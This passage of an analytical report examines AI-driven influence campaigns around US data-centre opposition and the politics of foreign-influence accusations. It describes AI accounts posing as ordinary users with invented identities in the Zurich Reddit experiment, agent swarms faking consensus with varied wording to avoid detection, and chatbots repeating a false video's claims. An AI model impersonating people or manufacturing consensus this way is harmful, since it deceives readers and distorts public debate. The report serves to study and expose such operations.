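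To move the average American adult's view of data centres by one point on a 0 to 100 scale, a campaign would need to have one conversation each with about 21 million of the country's 270 million adults, if each conversation shifted a person's view by 12.9 points. The median conversation in the first of the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and at that length the campaign would take up almost 5 million hours of people's time. For a one-point shift to remain after five to ten months, it would need about 142 million conversations, more than one for every two adults.

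An operator could start conversations by text message, as American political campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle. If an operator texted 100 million people and 1% held a full conversation, the average view across the country would initially move by about 0.05 points. That could matter in a very close vote, but an operation that large would be hard to hide from phone companies and reporters.

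Better writing can't make up for a lack of readers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was about one and a half times as persuasive as reading a message it wrote. Audience size varies far more than that from item to item. The data-centre posts that Linvill recovered had at most about 33 viewers each, by the estimate above, while the most-viewed vaccine link on Facebook received 54.9 million views.

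Small audiences are easier to reach. Anthropic found that one operation had copied a real activist's account and used the copy to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran, who had a reason to reply because they thought they knew the sender. Such a conversation could extract information or frighten someone into silence even if it had no measurable effect on national opinion.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

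Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside a survey, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

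Users of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The researchers decided not to publish the study after the moderators and many users objected.

The result makes it more plausible that AI accounts can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment. But getting people to read the comments, usually the main obstacle, was easy here because the forum's users ask strangers for counterarguments and read the replies. Few people browsing X or Facebook do that. A delta is also awarded publicly and may mean only that a comment raised a good point, and the researchers did not check whether users still held their new views weeks later.

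Another weakness of the comparison with human comments is that the researchers randomised which kind of AI comment a post received, but not whether a person or an AI replied. Human users choose which posts to answer and often write a sentence or two, so some of the difference may reflect effort rather than skill.

### Swarms that imitate a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 *Science* article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

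The proposed danger is a "synthetic consensus". AI agents would join separate communities, express the same view in each one's style, and like one another's posts so that the view seems popular. People often judge what is reasonable by what others around them appear to think, so some would adopt the view and repeat it.

If ten residents each say that a data centre has raised their bill, a reader has ten pieces of evidence, but at most one if a single operator runs all ten accounts. Older campaigns could also make one source look like many, but they often did it by copying the same text. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* applies this effect to campaigns in which AI rewords each copy. Varied wording also makes the accounts harder to detect.

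Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They accept that the Internet Research Agency's tweets had no detectable effect on opinions, but argue that relying on human staff limited how cheaply, often and adaptively the agency could post. In their view, AI can remove those limits, so the finding from 2016 may not apply to a swarm.

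Their argument is weakest where it depends on volume, because adding more accounts that nobody follows would achieve very little. Spamouflage posted hundreds of thousands of videos in a year without attracting much of an audience. The network that X found in 2026 had about 200,000 accounts, yet the posts Linvill recovered received no engagement.

The case that AI changes the estimates is stronger on persistence. One network that Twitter removed in 2022 had only 16 accounts but received 1.36 million likes, because its operators took part in a community and gained followers. If AI could run 10,000 such accounts and each attracted 1,000 real followers, they would have 10 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they followed. It is unclear whether followers would grow with the number of accounts, because users have limited attention and 10,000 similar personas would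 compete for it.

The first reported attempts don't settle whether AI-written persuasion changes the estimates. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a September report in the *New York Times*, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. Their operators used freely available Chinese models to run hundreds of agents, which opened accounts on several platforms and filled them with false posts. The newspaper called these campaigns "crude". A month later, Drozdiak (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials and researchers feared foreign operators would use AI to plan campaigns against the midterm elections, but that it was unclear whether they were doing so.

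These cases show that agents can run accounts. They provide no evidence that anyone mistook the posts for a majority view, though a more skilful swarm might escape notice. Researchers could test the psychological part of the argument by building an imitation feed, varying how many AI personas support a policy, and asking participants what they think most people believe. They would need data from the platforms to find out whether swarms attract real followers.

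### Campaigns that borrow an audience

The best recent evidence of reach comes from a campaign that relied on influencers. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren describe their new study of Storm-1516, the Russian operation that published the fake earthquake prediction about Armenia. Over a year and a half, they followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. The operators placed each story online, then used influencers to spread it among people likely to believe it.

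Each story contained an unusual word, such as "Cartier", that almost nobody had previously used in posts about Zelenskyy, so the researchers could count how many posts on X mentioned both him and the word. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on average.

That is a much wider spread than most covert campaigns achieve, but the count includes posts that mocked or corrected a story and any from the operation's own accounts. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the campaign's other stories. They measured what people talked about, not whether anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy changed. Linvill argues that the operators mainly wanted to change the conversation, which can influence politicians who mistake it for public opinion.

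Chatbots could offer influence operations another ready-made audience, since hundreds of millions of people use them each week. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated some of its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Users may trust a chatbot's answer more than a post from an unknown account. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know how many people asked about Talarico, what answers they received and whether they believed those answers.

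AI has made production cheaper, and it can now match or beat skilled people at persuasion in a text conversation. Getting real people's attention remains the main obstacle to changing public opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise treats the growth in quantity and quality as established and the influence on opinion as uncertain. But cheaper writing could increase reach indirectly, if operators spend the savings on influencers or established accounts. Attention is also less of an obstacle for a campaign that sends AI-written letters to legislators, because it needs only a few readers and opening mail is part of their job.

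## What accusations of foreign influence do to a debate

An influence operation that persuades nobody can still change a debate if people believe it worked. Some operators encourage that belief. Just before the 2018 US midterm elections, a website that claimed to represent the Internet Research Agency announced, without evidence, that the agency controlled the country's voting and counting systems. Facebook's investigators later called this tactic "perception hacking".

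A company or an official who wants to discredit a protest can claim that a foreign government is behind it. The protesters then have to prove that they are genuine before anyone will discuss their objections.

An accusation can also reach far more people than the operation did. X's announcement about Chinese accounts and data centres received more than five times as many views as the accounts' posts, even by the generous estimate above. It could therefore have affected opinion more than the posts did, though nobody has measured this.

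### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah protesters

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality, is the lead investor in the Stratos Project, a data centre planned for 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah. Hundreds of people protested in spring 2026 when the county approved it. Richards recounts that within days, O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government".

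On 11 May O'Leary made the accusation on Fox News and named three people and two organisations, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. One of the organisations was the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Utah. A later lawsuit lists ten more times he made similar claims over the following weeks.

WIRED reports that in a video that May, O'Leary used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy organisation. The institute published its report on 18 May, a week after the Fox interview, so he can't have based his first claims on the published version.

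On 25 June, 45 days after the interview, O'Leary wrote that he had no evidence tying any of those he had named to China. Fox's presenter, Maria Bartiromo, apologised the next day and said the network knew of no evidence either. KSL's *'Oops': Utah senator, Fox News apologize for linking data center foes* reports that Todd Weiler, a Utah senator, also apologised.

The advocacy group and two of the people sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. The third person, Taylor Knuth, sued in October. Knuth had left the group more than a month before the interview, and says his only part in the controversy was a few social media posts and private messages. He was looking for work at the time and says he lost his job leads. The court has not yet tested these claims.

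O'Leary's lawyers argued in response to the first lawsuit that no "reasonable viewer" had taken his statements as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). That argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the evidence as irrefutable. He and Fox also argue that the statements were protected speech, and Fox says it corrected the record on every programme where he had made them. They had asked the court to dismiss the first case before Knuth filed his.

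The accusation did not end the opposition. By early June the president of Utah's Senate was asking for a major data centre project in the state to be made considerably smaller. National polls also showed opposition rising that summer. But polls would not show whether a few residents kept quiet at a hearing for fear of being called Chinese agents on television.

### The requests for investigations

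On 4 June three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Their letter referred to "evidence that strongly suggests" such campaigns, according to Gizmodo. The letter relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and one by Power The Future, a right-leaning group.

These reports describe funding links, similar messages and shared ideology. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, notes that they do not establish direct coordination between a foreign government and any particular American campaign. Similar messages are very weak evidence of coordination. If 61% of American adults oppose a local data centre, as Annenberg found, about 165 million people agree with the Chinese accounts on that point.

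Funding is better evidence, but its source and purpose matter. The Bitcoin Policy Institute writes that foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups. It names two donors, the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the foundation of the British billionaire Alan Parker. It says a "significant portion" now goes to organisations leading the campaign against data centres, but those organisations may also spend the money on other causes.

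Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department on 10 June to request a full investigation. Cotton (2026) cites two sources, the institute's report and a 2023 *New York Times* article about Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups. The letter repeats the $2 billion figure just after a passage about the Chinese government and doesn't mention the Swiss and British donors, so a reader could easily assume the money was Chinese.

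Cotton also objected that two of the four speakers on an AI panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders had Chinese government affiliations. The panel, however, was openly announced. Cotton did accept that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

Other organisations then described the evidence in stronger terms. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cotton had "disclosed" a covert Chinese campaign, a word that could suggest he had revealed secret intelligence. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the House letter and wrote that it pointed to "compelling evidence" of foreign actors behind coordinated efforts to create opposition. Both letters depended largely on the same think-tank report.

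When asked on the day of the House letter whether he was worried that China was funding the movement, President Trump said he was not. His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local". Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, called the letter's claims "disingenuous attacks" and attributed the opposition to energy bills, water use and pollution.

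On 29 June, Fox News reported that a grand jury in Manhattan was investigating Singham. Nomani (2026), in *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*, describes an inquiry into alleged financial crimes that followed a Fox investigation published in March. Crozier (2026), in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, also describes the inquiry, citing one unnamed source. It does not appear to have resulted from Cotton's letter. A grand jury can investigate someone without bringing charges.

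In July six House members sent the Justice Department another request, asking whether groups campaigning on AI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign interest to disclose it. The members' letter cites OpenAI's June report but does not mention its finding that the Chinese posts had attracted hardly any real engagement.

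As of early December 2026, neither the committee nor the Justice Department appears to have published evidence that a foreign government directed a local campaign against a data centre. Prosecutors could still find that Chinese state money reached some activist groups. That would matter for any project those groups helped to block, but it would not make residents with no ties to those groups foreign agents.

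### The shale gas accusation of 2014

An earlier dispute over shale gas followed a similar course. In June 2014 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then NATO's secretary general, said at the London think tank Chatham House that Russia had engaged actively with environmental groups opposed to shale gas to keep Europe dependent on Russian gas. He said allies had told him this, but he named no groups and published no documents.

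Russia had a plausible motive, because European shale gas would have competed with the exports of Gazprom, its state-controlled gas company. Officials in Romania and Lithuania, where the American company Chevron had faced protests, also suspected Russian involvement. Andrew Higgins of *The New York Times* investigated in late 2014 and found that nobody had produced clear proof of it.

Evidence of related activity appeared later. In January 2017 US intelligence agencies reported that RT had broadcast programmes against fracking, a technique for extracting shale gas. The agencies thought the programmes probably reflected Russian concern about Gazprom's profits. The House Science Committee's staff then found the Internet Research Agency's posts about energy. In 2021 a Gazprom subsidiary gave €20 million to a German state's climate foundation, which helped complete the Nord Stream 2 pipeline.

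None of this shows that Russia paid or directed the groups Rasmussen accused. RT's programmes were open propaganda, the agency's posts mostly targeted Americans, and the German foundation supported a gas pipeline. Rasmussen's allies may have had intelligence they could not publish, but after more than a decade the public still cannot check the claim.

The accusation also explains little about what happened to shale gas in Europe. France and Bulgaria had banned fracking by early 2012. Poland's government strongly supported drilling, but companies left, largely because their wells produced disappointing results.

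American politicians kept using the accusation. In 2017 two House Republicans, Lamar Smith and Randy Weber, asked the Treasury to investigate whether Russia was funding American opponents of fracking. No charges against those groups are known to have followed. Weber was also one of the six members who signed the July 2026 letter about AI.

### Experiments on alarm and foreign backing

Warnings about disinformation can have side effects. In a survey experiment with Americans, reported in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch had some participants read an account that stressed the dangers of disinformation. The alarmist account made people see disinformation as a greater threat, lowered their satisfaction with democracy and increased their support for restrictions on online communication.

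These were survey answers, and the effects may fade. Lower satisfaction may also be reasonable, since an accurate warning about a serious threat should worry people. Exaggerated warnings are more troubling, because they may lead people to support limits on speech to prevent harm that a campaign never caused.

Warnings can also make people doubt accurate information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These generally reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. If a person sees 95 true claims for every 5 false ones, and a method makes them reject an extra 1% of each, they reject 19 more true claims for each additional false one.

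Accusations of foreign backing seem to divide people by party. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans to judge hypothetical cases of foreign interference in a US election, varying which party the foreign country helped. People were more likely to condemn the interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the country helped the party they opposed. An accusation of foreign influence in the debate over data centres might therefore mainly convince people who already support data centres.

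In a study in Jordan, Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal (2015) told some participants that the United States supported electing more women to parliament. The effect on participants' own support depended on their attitude to the Jordanian government. This suggests that foreign backing discredits a cause more with some people than with others.

People also tend to suspect their opponents of being fake. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), Yan, Yang and colleagues asked Americans to tell human Twitter accounts from bots. Republicans tended to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats tended to mistake conservative humans for bots. Someone who has just read news of 200,000 Chinese accounts may similarly mistake neighbours who post against a data centre for fake accounts.

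No published experiment appears to have tested the accusation most relevant to this report, that foreign accounts are involved in opposition to a technology. Researchers could test it by describing a protest against a data centre to all participants and randomly dividing them into three groups. The first group would be told nothing more, the second that Chinese accounts had posted about the protest, and the third that Chinese accounts had posted about it but reached almost nobody. Researchers could then ask all three groups whether officials should listen to the protesters. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points between any two.

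### The case for exposing campaigns

The risk of false accusations does not justify keeping real campaigns secret. People have a legitimate interest in knowing that the Chinese operators were pretending to be Americans. Even a network with little reach can gain legitimacy if nobody exposes it, as DiResta warns. The Iran-linked account 10Votes81 gained legitimacy this way on a small scale in 2022.

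Secrecy can also let a harmful campaign continue. The Pentagon's anti-vaccine posts went on for months after Facebook complained privately. By contrast, when influencers made Fazze's offer public, the reporting that followed led Facebook to Fazze's fake accounts.

Disclosure may protect people from persuasion as well. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed Germans pro-Russian comments like those paid commenters post under news articles, and warned some participants beforehand. The comments shifted opinions. A warning that rebutted their specific arguments reduced this effect at first, but not two weeks later. A company that knows what a network is posting may therefore do more good by promptly explaining it than by issuing general warnings about foreign propaganda.

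OpenAI published its report 11 weeks before X's announcement. DiResta finds the delay remarkable and says platforms would once have discussed such a network with each other.

Some people will misuse even a careful disclosure. DiResta describes politicians inflating X's count of 200 accounts to 200,000, and compares them to people on the left who dismissed opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016. But if companies disclosed nothing, rumours and leaks would be harder to correct because nobody would have reliable figures.

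### How to disclose a campaign without discrediting real people

DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The number of accounts shows effort. To indicate reach, a company also has to state how many people outside the network saw the posts, preferably in the country the operators were targeting. The two 2026 announcements differed considerably in what they provided:

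| Information | OpenAI, June 2026 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Probably a private technology company with government clients, for one campaign | Suspected Chinese accounts |
| Reasons for the link to China | Prompts in Simplified Chinese, work reports | None given |
| Audience | Little real engagement | No figures |
| Relation to the real debate | Operators were using existing concerns | Called the debate "legitimate" |

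X made clear how few of the accounts had posted about AI and energy policy, but headlines still gave the impression that the campaign had succeeded. Axios titled its article "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage", though it wrote in the text that opposition was "very real". A reader who saw only the headline would have learned nothing about the campaign's size.

A company can reduce this risk by starting its announcement with how far the posts spread. For the posts that Linvill recovered, the first sentence might be: "At least 59 fake accounts made 90 posts about data centres, and none received a like, share or reply." The company could then give the total number of views, explain why it thinks the operators were in China and say how confident it is. If it has no view figures for other platforms, it should say that too.

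A disclosure should also separate three claims: that a foreign account repeated a group's message, that the group took foreign money, and that a foreign government directed the group. Each requires different evidence. A bank transfer can show that a group received money but not that the donor controlled the group, and a foreign account can repost a group's message without the group knowing. Companies and officials should name real people only when they have evidence about those people, and should ask them for a response before publishing.

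Finally, outsiders need enough data to check the accusation. Twitter provided this data for the 2022 midterm networks, so DiResta and colleagues could report engagement themselves and discuss the limits of Twitter's evidence about who ran the accounts. If a company can't release posts publicly without exposing real users who replied to them, it can give approved researchers access and let them publish totals.
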